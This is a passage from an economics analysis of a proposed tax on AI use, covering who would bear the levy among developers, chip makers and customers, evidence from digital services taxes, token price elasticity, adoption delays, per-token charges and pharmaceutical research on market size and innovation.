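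Anthropic's price cuts fit the scarcity account poorly. In the simple model, a seller with no spare capacity has no reason to cut prices, yet price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Newer models may need less computing for each request, so the same chips can serve more customers, or Anthropic may have accepted lower margins to keep customers from leaving for a rival. If competition is holding prices down, developers would also hesitate to be the first to add a levy to customers' bills.

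### How much developers could absorb

Estimates of developers' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, vary widely. Before Anthropic had published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) put its gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. According to Galileo Research (2026), a second-hand source, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%.

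The published accounts set an upper limit on the share of revenue spent on computing to serve customers. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, which warns that this figure covers more than serving customers' requests. Revenue was $16.96 billion. Computing to serve customers therefore cost at most 58% of revenue, and the true share was lower because part of the expense was for research. These figures make the illustrative developer's 40% plausible.

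A 3% levy on that quarter's revenue would have come to about $509 million, less than the price reductions cost. But Anthropic's margin after research and other expenses is smaller than its gross margin. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. These figures exclude stock-based pay and a donation programme. Absorbing a 3% levy in full would take a fifth of the 15% margin. A 10% levy would take two-thirds, and the company would soon have to raise prices, cut spending or get better terms from its suppliers.

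### Passing the levy back to cloud companies and chip makers

A levy on AI use also lowers what a chip is worth to the developer that rents it. If the levy cuts the revenue from an hour on a chip by 10%, developers will offer less for that hour. When the number of chips is fixed, their owners do better by accepting a lower rent than by leaving them idle. Cloud companies that earn lower rents will offer Nvidia less for new chips.

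Nvidia could afford to absorb a levy by cutting its chip prices. In the quarter to 25 October, its gross margin was 74.8% and it earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to supply. A 10% price cut would lower the margin to 72%, and secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia already expects 71% to 72% next quarter. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, while a 10% levy on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $1.7 billion over roughly the same period. If Nvidia's shareholders bore that levy through lower profits, the same chips would still get made, and neither AI use nor frontier research would have to fall. Over several years, lower profits might slow Nvidia's own work on better chips,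 although it could cut share buybacks long before it cut research.

Recovering the levy from suppliers looks harder for a single developer. The illustrative developer spends 40 on computing to serve customers, so it would need a 25% cut in the rent on that computing to recover a levy of 10 entirely from suppliers. If half of the 40 ultimately pays for Nvidia chips, Nvidia makes a gross profit of about 15 on them and would have to give up two-thirds of it to cover the levy. A 3% levy would take a fifth of that profit. Cloud companies could also bear some of the levy.

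Who bears the levy in the meantime depends on contracts. A developer that rents at the market rate benefits as soon as rents fall, while one that has committed to a fixed rate for years gets no relief until its contract ends. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that its customers, by contrast, are free to leave. Yet the $5.0 billion of short-term compute was about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, so much of its bill could adjust quickly. That share should shrink, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

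About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. How much of a levy OpenAI could pass back to its suppliers would therefore depend largely on its negotiation with Microsoft.

Two things could keep chip makers from absorbing much of a levy. If Nvidia has a queue of buyers at today's price, a levy may shorten the queue without lowering the price. And if the levy covers only one country, buyers elsewhere will keep bidding. In their model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that American buyers would pay 60% of a tariff on AI servers and that sellers would absorb the rest.

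Albrecht expects the burden to move the other way over time. He argues that when investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on computing capital shifts from its owners to workers, through lower wages, and to buyers, through higher prices for every product made with AI. This free-expansion case applies to the ordinary return that investors need before they will build a data centre. It applies less to Nvidia's profits, because Nvidia would still make chips if it earned considerably less on each one.

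### What platforms did about digital services taxes

Nobody has yet measured pass-through for an AI levy, and Irwin and colleagues list it among the questions researchers still need to model. The nearest precedent is the digital services tax, which several countries charge on large internet platforms' revenue from local residents. The rate is 2% in the United Kingdom, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 5% in Austria and Turkey. The United States has threatened tariffs in response.

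The largest platforms now bill customers for digital services taxes. Google began adding the charge as a separate line on advertisers' invoices in November 2020, according to MediaPost, and its surcharges closely match the tax rates, according to Michel's *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*. Amazon passed the British tax on to the merchants who sell through its site, according to Bunn's *Who will Ultimately Pay the Digital Services Tax in the UK?*, and did the same in France. Meta paid the taxes itself for years until 1 July 2026, when it introduced "location fees" equal to the tax rates, according to EMARKETER's *Meta passes 'location fees' onto businesses, raising ad costs across Europe*. Meta now charges $103 for $100 of advertising in Italy.

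A surcharge on the invoice is weak evidence that advertisers bear the tax. Google and Meta sell much of their advertising by auction, and an advertiser who knows that 3% will be added can bid 3% less. The platform would then bear the tax.

Fees and shop prices are better evidence. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that merchants largely passed the increase on to shoppers. According to their 2025 draft, they compared what Amazon charged merchants for storing, packing and delivering goods in four countries that introduced the tax with what it charged in Germany, which did not. Fees rose by the full amount of the tax in France and Spain and by more than that in the United Kingdom. In Italy the rise was small and not statistically significant.

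The draft then compares prices for identical products sold by merchants who paid those fees and by Amazon itself, whose own sales the tax did not cover. The merchants' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% after the tax. In France, Spain and the United Kingdom, shoppers paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 euros or pounds for each euro or pound that Amazon owed in tax, which Langenmayr and Muddasani attribute to rounding, other fees and merchants' pricing strategies. Amazon competes with these merchants and may have changed its own prices in response, which weakens the comparison. Book prices support the main result, because French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books, and book prices there did not change while prices of other goods did.

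AI developers could pass a levy on to customers in a similar way. Casar's bill starts at a similar rate, 3% of revenue, and a developer could easily add a line to its invoices. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* suggests that platforms might bear these taxes themselves because an extra sale costs them so little. A seller with no cost per sale maximizes profit by maximizing revenue, and the price that does this is the same whether it keeps all of the revenue or 97% of it. AI developers do have costs for serving customers, as Amazon does for its warehouses, so they have more reason than an advertising platform to raise prices.

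But Amazon could expand its warehouses more easily than developers can get chips, and each of these countries is a small part of Amazon's business. Both differences suggest that pass-through would be lower for an American levy on AI, at least at first. Pass-through also depends on the form of the tax. If the illustrative developer were a monopolist with straight-line demand, a 10% tax on revenue would raise its price by only about 2%, while a fixed charge of 10 per unit would raise it by 5%.

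### Half the levy passed on

Full pass-through after a few years and very little in the first year are both plausible, so half is a reasonable middle assumption, though not an estimate. With a levy of 10 on a price of 100, users pay 5% more and the developer receives 5% less per unit. After serving costs of 40, the developer has 55 left instead of 60, or about 8% less, before counting any fall in use.

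The table shows how much contracts and suppliers could change that. Use stays the same in every row.

| Situation | Extra paid by users | Lost by developer | Lost by cloud and chip companies | Developer has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity fixed, developer's rents locked in | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Capacity fixed, rents fall by the full levy | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Half passed on, rents locked in | 5 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
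| Half passed on, suppliers absorb 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 57 |
| Capacity expands freely | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

When market rents fall, they fall for research as well as for serving customers. A developer that rents its research compute at the market rate could then run the same experiments for less money. The last column does not include this saving.

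## How much a higher price slows adoption

If developers pass on half of a 10% levy, users pay 5% more. Some customers will then use less AI, and some firms that were about to adopt it will delay. There is better evidence on reduced use than on delayed adoption, because companies that sell tokens can count how many they sell, but nobody records which firms nearly adopted.

### What sets the pace

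New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms adopt early, many more follow within a fairly short time, and the rest trickle in. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share of firms using it = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the share of firms that will ever adopt, m is the date when half of those firms have adopted, and r sets the speed. The share that has adopted rises fastest at m, by K × r ÷ 4 a year. If K is 80% and r is 0.5, the fastest rise is 10 percentage points a year.

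Learning or falling prices can produce this S-shaped adoption curve. With learning, firms copy other firms they know, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users remain. With falling prices, suppose each firm buys once the price drops below some level, and most firms' levels are close together. As the price falls, a few firms buy first, then most firms, then the rest. A levy delays adoption directly if price drives the curve, but only by leaving fewer users to copy if learning does.

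Tokens are also only part of the cost of adoption. Firms have to reorganise work and train staff before they see much benefit, so measured productivity can stall or fall at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Economists at a workshop summarised in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* also thought that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions to automate. Whatever a model costs, a hospital has to satisfy its lawyers before the model reads patient records.

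Many buyers choose more expensive models even when the price difference is very large. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet in December 2025, open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Buyers may worry about privacy or customer support, or the tests may miss differences in quality.

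### American adoption in 2026

Ramp, a corporate spending platform, uses its customers' payments to track the share of American businesses that buy AI. That share was 56.8% in its October 2026 update, one point higher than a month earlier. It was 45% in November 2025, when adoption had stopped rising, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most firms, as SemiAnalysis points out, so the share among all American businesses is probably much lower.

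In these figures, a firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a firm running thousands of agents. SemiAnalysis, using Ramp's data, puts yearly AI spending per employee at $136 for the median customer and almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile. A 5% price rise would cost the median customer $6.80 per employee and the 99th-percentile customer about $4,500. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Total token use therefore depends mostly on a few heavy users, but AI's spread through the economy depends on the many firms that spend less.

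ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that taxes on AI use would fall hardest on small firms, because large technology companies can absorb the cost. That seems right for a startup whose product runs on another company's model, but less plausible for a typical small business, where an extra $6.80 per employee is less than the cost of an hour's staff training.

Heavy users watch the price. Their spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, though summer holidays may explain some of that. Some companies now steer staff towards mid-range models by default, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. A firm that switches to a cheaper model still uses AI, so diffusion continues, but the developer earns less from it.

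Ramp's data also suggest that token prices are not what keeps most firms from adopting AI. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68, yet growth in adoption slowed over the summer. This is weak evidence, since many firms pay by subscription and growth tends to slow anyway as a technology spreads.

### How much less customers use

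Economists usually write the price elasticity of demand as a negative number. At −1, a 1% price increase reduces use by about 1%, and customers' total spending stays the same.

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how customers respond to price. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could separate the effect of price from differences between models. They used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter and controlled for each host's speed, response delay and the amount of text it accepts at once.

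Comparing all models on the same day gives a price elasticity of −0.55. This understates the response, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Comparing hosts of the same model gives −1.08. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, −1.11, also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5.

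A levy would probably reduce use by less than this in the short run. When one host raises its price, customers can move to another that runs the same model, but a levy raises every host's price at once. Demirer and colleagues expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller than their estimate. Some of the measured response was also automatic, because OpenRouter's software picks the host for many requests, partly on price. The long-run response could be larger, because the study captures only day-to-day changes and firms may take months to decide whether to use AI at all.

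*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, another analysis of OpenRouter data, by whoisnnamdi, finds an elasticity of almost exactly −1. Within a given model, price explains only 18% of the variation in token volume. The matching result is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it comes from the same marketplace, whose customers are disproportionately startups and programmers.

OpenAI's discounts in summer 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that for most of a 19-day period, customers paid 60% less for OpenAI's mid-range Terra model and 90% less for the cheaper Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, the family's top model, which stayed at full price. Dividing the logarithm of the change in use by the logarithm of the change in price gives elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna.

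Most of this was switching too. Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. The models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so use would have grown somewhat anyway. About a third of the customers who tried them kept using them in the six days after the discounts ended. This does not establish that a temporary price change has lasting effects, because OpenAI had meanwhile cut Luna's list price by 80%, so those customers were not returning to the old price.

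The boom in AI spending is a poor guide to elasticity because better models and new uses can raise spending at any given price, and they probably account for much of the boom. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly token spending by businesses rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports an economist's view that spending is rising because tokens are cheaper. Lower prices do raise spending if demand is more elastic than −1, but Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat during 2025.

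Epoch AI makes a better case for a high elasticity in the long run. If AI can do the work of employees, cheaper AI lets firms replace more labour with it, and spending on AI rises. Computers' share of American GDP similarly grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 while the cost of computing collapsed, and then the share fell. Whether spending on AI levels off in the same way depends on how many jobs AI can eventually do.

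An elasticity of −1 is a reasonable central assumption for a levy that lasts a few years. When the illustrative developer passed on half the levy, it had 55 left before any fall in use. The table shows what happens when use falls.

| Elasticity | Change in use | Government collects | Developer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 55.0 |
| −0.5 | −2.4% | 9.8 | 53.7 |
| −1 | −4.8% | 9.5 | 52.4 |
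| −2 | −9.3% | 9.1 | 49.9 |

At an elasticity of −1, the developer has 52.4 left instead of 60, a drop of about 13%. Most of the drop comes from the part of the levy the developer absorbs, and only 2.6 comes from lost use. If it cannot return the chips it no longer needs, it has 50.5 left.

### A 5% rise against falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose an accounting firm will start using AI once a model good enough to sort its invoices costs less than a certain amount. At that rate of decline, a levy that adds 5% to the price delays adoption by about a week (ln(1.05) ÷ ln(13) = 0.019 years). A levy would have to make AI 13 times as expensive to delay the firm by a full year.

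Other estimates of the price decline imply similar delays. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which makes the delay 8 to 11 days. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If every firm started a week late, the share of businesses using AI would be about a quarter of a percentage point lower at any given time, based on Ramp's figure of 1 point of new adoption a month.

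The calculation assumes that the firm wants a fixed level of ability, but many buyers don't. On OpenRouter, the median token in January 2025 came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of test results, and by the end of the year the median was 0.44. Developers of closed models tend to keep a model's launch price for its whole life and release the next version at about the same price. A programmer who always moves to the newest version therefore doesn't get the 13-fold fall in price. The programmer's bill is 5% higher than it would be without the levy, both this year and next, although next year's model is better.

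Prices can also go up. According to Willison, Google scheduled the price of its two main Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens. Customers who accept that increase are unlikely to stop using AI because of a 5% increase.

Ramp's average price fell 41% over about six months, equivalent to a nearly threefold fall in a year. At that rate, the decline offsets a 5% price increase in about 17 days. The average fell both because models became cheaper and because customers moved to weaker ones, so only part of the decline is a real saving.

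The levy may not delay adoption at all for a firm that needs a year to reorganise its work. By the time the firm is ready, the price of a good-enough model will have fallen by far more than the levy raised it.

A levy's effect on adoption is brief only if prices keep falling, and frontier research is one reason they do. Willison (2026) notes in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that when OpenAI cut Luna's price, it credited Sol with finding ways to run the models more efficiently. A levy that substantially slowed research would therefore also slow price cuts and prolong its own effect on adoption.

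### A fixed charge per token

A percentage levy shrinks in dollars as AI gets cheaper, but a fixed charge per token doesn't. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. The tax would exempt open-source models and AI run on users' own devices. BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* gives his revenue estimate as $10 billion a year. At 50 cents per million, that implies 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

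A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would have equaled 43% of the average price that Ramp's customers paid in March 2026, and 74% by September because the price had fallen. The starting rate in Casar's bill is 3%, or about 2 cents at the September price. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February, so the 50-cent charge would have cost Meta $35 million that month.

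Prices vary widely across models. Ramp also published what businesses actually paid for individual models in April, and the last column shows how much a 50-cent charge would add if providers passed on all of it.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Increase from 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $0.07 | 714% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.40 | 125% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.62 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.00 | 50% |
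| GPT-5.5 | $1.42 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | $2.31 | 22% |

The charge would price out high-volume, low-value work first. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, $0.17 for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Adding fifty cents per million tokens would roughly quadruple the input price for legal work and translation, and raise it by 36% for search optimisation. These differences have little to do with how much each use is worth to society.

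Agents are another difficult case because they reread the same text many times. Developers charge much less for this cached input, which the model has already processed and stored. Google charged $0.10 per million cached tokens on the main Gemini 4 models until December and $0.20 afterwards. If the law taxed cached tokens like any others, a charge of $0.50 per million would have added 500% to the price before the increase and 250% after it.

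A price cut can suddenly make a fixed per-token charge much larger relative to the price. In July, OpenAI reduced Luna's list price from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Noqta (2026). A tax of 50 cents per million input tokens would have gone from half the price to two and a half times the price. Congress could avoid this by lowering the charge as prices fall, but the charge would then be close to a percentage levy.

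A fixed charge also makes expensive models relatively cheaper, which economists call the Alchian–Allen effect. Sol's input price fell to $4 in August, 20 times Luna's $0.20, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The charge would raise those prices to $4.50 and $0.70, so Sol would cost about 6.4 times as much as Luna. A percentage levy would leave the ratio at 20. Under the fixed charge, customers who could use either model for a job would have more reason to choose Sol. Cuban's tax would therefore fall mainly on everyday use, and it might move some of the remaining sales towards frontier models.

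Another difficulty is that a per-token tax can charge different amounts for the same work, as David Friedman argues in a reply to Cuban summarised by The AI Daily Brief. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. Text that incurred 50 cents of tax in English could incur $5 or more in one of those languages. Even in English, a provider that uses many cheap tokens would owe more than a rival that charges the same for the same work but uses fewer tokens. The problem may grow if developers stop billing by the token. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay for completed work instead.

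### When a small tax closes a whole market

Fixed costs can make a small tax do more damage than the elasticity of demand suggests. Austan Goolsbee's *The Value of Broadband and the Deadweight Loss of Taxing New Technology* (2006) examines what would have happened if governments had taxed broadband early in its spread. It uses survey answers about what people would pay for a connection in the late 1990s, when few homes had one, to estimate demand in different parts of the United States. It then considers both the subscribers a tax would drive away where service existed and the places that providers would no longer find worth serving because they couldn't recover their fixed costs.

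Suppose a broadband provider must spend 100 a year to serve a town, however many people subscribe, and expects to earn 103 from subscribers after its running costs. Without a tax, it makes 3, so it enters. If a tax takes 5 of those earnings, it loses 2, so it stays away. Residents lose the whole benefit of broadband, including those who would have paid the tax, and the government collects nothing. In a city where the provider expects to earn 200, the same tax rate takes about 10 and the service goes ahead.

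A standard estimate of the economic loss from a tax counts only buyers who give up a product that is still on sale. Goolsbee argues that early in a technology's spread, many markets are barely worth serving, so a tax can keep sellers out of them, and the resulting loss can be large compared with the revenue.

The parallel is imperfect because AI developers don't have to lay cable to each town. Their models are available almost everywhere as soon as they go on sale. The fixed costs fall instead on firms that reorganise around AI and on software companies that build applications for a particular trade or language. Such applications are still at an early stage outside a few industries, according to the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' study, as quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*.

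A software company that must spend 100 to build a tool for dentists, and expects to earn 105 after paying for tokens, would make a profit of 5. A 5% rise in token prices would wipe out that profit only if the company expected to spend at least 100 on tokens. Many applications would still be worth building. A fixed charge that tripled the price of a cheap model would stop far more of them, because a token bill of 2.5 before the charge would be enough to wipe out the same profit. If token prices were falling quickly, the company might build the tool only a little later, though the wait could be long if few dentists wanted it.

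### Slowing use and raising money

Gordon and Patel describe a tension between slowing AI and raising revenue. This tension is stronger when demand is more elastic. Each cell in the table shows the change in use and then the revenue for a market with sales of 100, assuming that sellers pass on the whole levy.

| Levy | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5%, 9.5 | −9%, 9.1 | −17%, 8.3 |
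| 50% | −18%, 40.8 | −33%, 33.3 | −56%, 22.2 |
| 100% | −29%, 70.7 | −50%, 50.0 | −75%, 25.0 |
| 200% | −42%, 115.5 | −67%, 66.7 | −89%, 22.2 |

At an elasticity of −1, customers' total spending, including the tax, doesn't change, so use falls by the share of spending that goes to tax. A higher rate therefore raises more revenue and slows AI more. When demand is more elastic, a government that wants both may have to choose between them. At −2, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 100%, and higher rates slow AI further but raise less revenue.

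At the rates in Casar's bill, Gordon and Patel are right in practice. With an elasticity of −1, a 3% levy that sellers passed on in full would cut use by about 3%, which would be hard to notice in a market where spending has recently multiplied within a year. Halving use would take a 100% levy at the same elasticity. Cuban wants his tax both to make AI companies more efficient and to help pay down the federal debt, but it would raise less money as companies used fewer tokens.

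Gordon and Patel also count the lost productivity as a cost, since a smaller economy yields less revenue from every other tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, goes further, calling it foolish to design policy to slow adoption because countries that were slow to adopt new technology have often fallen behind. Someone who wants workers to have more time to adjust would accept some of that loss. But a 3% levy would give workers very little extra time, unless it kept firms out of markets that were barely worth entering.

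## Whether smaller sales lead to less research: evidence from other industries

Under the central assumptions, a 10% levy reduces what the illustrative developer has left after serving costs from 60 to 52.4. Nobody has yet measured how much research an AI developer would cut in response. The best evidence on whether smaller sales lead to less research comes from medicine, because the market for a drug can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to research, such as an ageing population.

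### The market-size effect

A company pays for research once, however many people buy the result. Suppose a new model would cost 80 to develop and bring in 90 over its life, after serving costs. The developer would go ahead, but not if a levy cut the 90 to 78. Most companies have some projects that are barely worth doing, so they tend to do less research when they expect to sell less. Economists call this the market-size effect.

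Expected future sales affect research more than present sales do, because companies pay for research before they can sell the results. A developer deciding in 2027 whether to train a model for release in 2028 cares about the levy in 2028 and after. A levy scheduled to start in 2028 could therefore reduce research in 2027, while a levy that everyone expected to lapse at the end of 2027 might hardly affect it. Present sales also affect how much research a company does if outside money costs it more than its own, as Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) explain in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*.

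Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, model an industry in which one company sells the best product until a rival overtakes it. Companies keep adding research until its cost equals what they can expect to earn from it, which gives:

innovations per year = (innovations per dollar of research × the leader's yearly profit) − interest rate

Suppose $100 million of research produces one innovation on average, the leader makes $50 million a year in profit, and the interest rate is 10%. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 innovations a year, so a leader lasts two and a half years on average. If a levy cuts the leader's profit by 10%, to $45 million, leading for that long is no longer worth the $100 million it costs to win. Companies cut research until it has fallen by 12.5% and produces 0.35 innovations a year. Each leader then lasts nearly three years on average, long enough to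 recover the cost.

### Drugs and vaccines

Comparing companies' sales with their research spending doesn't show whether sales affect research, since good research also produces sales. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the baby boomers. Between 1970 and 2000, it shrank the market for young people's drugs relative to the market for middle-aged people's drugs, regardless of what research laboratories did.

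Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys to find how much people of each age spent on each. They used this to calculate each category's potential market, meaning how sales would have changed if only the numbers and incomes of people in each age group had changed. They then counted the new drugs that American regulators approved in each category. When a category's potential market grew by 1% relative to the others, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, and the number of drugs with a new active ingredient rose by about 3.5%.

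The number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual drug use, which also grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market. That 4% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 7%, and the main result loses statistical significance when antibiotics are excluded.

The timing supports the emphasis on future sales. The number of drugs with new active ingredients responded most strongly to market size five years later. Because a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies were responding to changes they expected 10 to 20 years ahead.

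Government policy can change a market more suddenly. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* examines three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Companies then started about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines against these diseases, after allowing for trends in vaccines that the policies didn't affect. The increase came roughly a year after each policy took effect.

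The response was much smaller in dollars, as each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led to about 6 cents of extra yearly research investment. Finkelstein also found no effect on animal trials or patents, so companies may have been moving existing ideas into human trials instead of looking for new ones.

The 1986 decision came with an excise tax on the vaccines, and in return the government compensated injured patients. Vaccine makers still had more reason to develop new products than before, because protection from lawsuits was worth more to them than they paid in tax. An AI levy's effect on research could likewise depend on what the government does with the money.

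Dubois and colleagues used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to predict what each new drug would earn over its life. They used population, national income and deaths from each type of disease to isolate changes in demand that the drugs hadn't caused. Their main estimate was that a 1% larger market brought 0.23% more new drugs, with results ranging from 0.03% to 0.32% across their methods.

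At 0.23%, it takes about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue to bring one more drug to market. That is plausible given what drugs cost to develop. Developing one costs $800 million to $1 billion in the cited estimates, and about half of revenue goes on production, distribution and marketing, so a drug needs sales of $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

### Why the estimates differ

Dubois and colleagues doubt Acemoglu and Linn's 4% because it seems to imply that additional drugs get cheaper to find as companies look for more of them. The 4% is a response to potential sales. Converting it to actual sales lowers it to about 1%, which is much closer to Dubois and colleagues' 0.23% but still about four times as large.

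There are good reasons to expect a 1% larger market to bring less than 1% more drugs. Additional drugs for the same disease increase competition and lower prices. In a simple model that Dubois and colleagues use, the number of drugs grows with the square root of the number of patients, so twice as many patients bring only 41% more drugs. Companies may also duplicate each other's research or use up the easiest discoveries first.

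Studies that compare diseases can also pick up researchers moving from one disease to another. If ten teams move from arthritis research to heart research, heart research looks responsive to its market even though the total amount of research hasn't changed. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge this, and when they drop their controls for changes that affected all drugs at once, the response falls to 0.22% for non-generic drugs and 0.41% for new active ingredients. These figures are unreliable because regulation and science also changed over those 30 years. The 0.22% also doesn't confirm the 0.23% found by Dubois and colleagues, who kept such controls.

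A levy on all AI models would leave researchers no untaxed kind of model to switch to, so the relevant measure is how much total research falls when sales fall. Total research probably responds less to sales than research in any single category does.

Studies of drug prices may be a closer match, because a levy, like a price cut, reduces what a seller keeps from each sale. Dubois and colleagues cite one study in which drug companies' research spending rose by 0.58% for each 1% increase in prices, and another in which a 1% increase in expected American prices brought 0.5% more drugs into development. If AI developers responded the same way to receiving 5% less per unit, they would cut research by about 3%.

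### Medicare's price negotiations

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate the prices of some older drugs, creating a new test in the United States of whether lower revenue reduces research. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review from the University of Southern California, estimates that innovation typically changes by 0.25% to 1.5% in the long run for each 1% change in revenue. A 10% loss of revenue would then reduce innovation by 2.5% to 15%.

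The early evidence is disputed. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body, found that companies started fewer trials of already approved drugs after the law passed, while government-funded trials did not decline. According to Becaris Publishing, the council's follow-up, *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), covers trials that began between July 2014 and June 2025 and shows a sustained decline in industry trials.

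Government-funded trials are a useful comparison because their funders don't depend on drug sales. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which would have discouraged companies more than public agencies. The council's members also have a stake in the result.

Girvan's think-tank study, *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, estimates that negotiating the first ten prices will save about $18.6 billion through 2033 with little effect on future drugs. Even if that is right, a company may stop testing an old drug for new uses, because it has fewer years left to sell it at full price, and still look for new drugs as hard as before.

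### Taxes on profits and incomes

Critics of AI levies sometimes cite evidence that taxes in general reduce innovation. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the most detailed evidence. It follows American inventors through patent records from 1920 onwards and compares those records with state and federal tax rates.

The study measures tax by the share of income a taxpayer keeps. If a state raises corporate tax from 20% to 21%, companies keep 79% of their profits instead of 80%, a fall of 1.25%. At the state level, patents fell by 1.3% to 2.8% for each 1% fall in the share that companies kept, so this increase would reduce the state's patents by 1.6% to 3.5%. The average quality of patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, did not change significantly.

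Most of that loss came from inventors moving to other states, which leaves the national total roughly unchanged. Akcigit and colleagues found that an individual inventor working at a company produced only 0.49% fewer patents for each 1% fall in the share companies kept. The same tax increase would therefore reduce each inventor's patents by about 0.6%. Using the state figure to predict the effect of a national levy would overstate that effect several times over.

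A corporate tax also reduces the return on research less than a levy on sales does, because companies can deduct research costs from their profits. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a model that costs nothing to run and brings in 110 a year later. With a 21% corporate tax and an immediate deduction, the research costs the developer 79 and the sales bring in 86.90 after tax, so it still earns 10%. If the developer instead absorbs a 10% levy on sales, it spends 100 and receives 99, so the project loses money.

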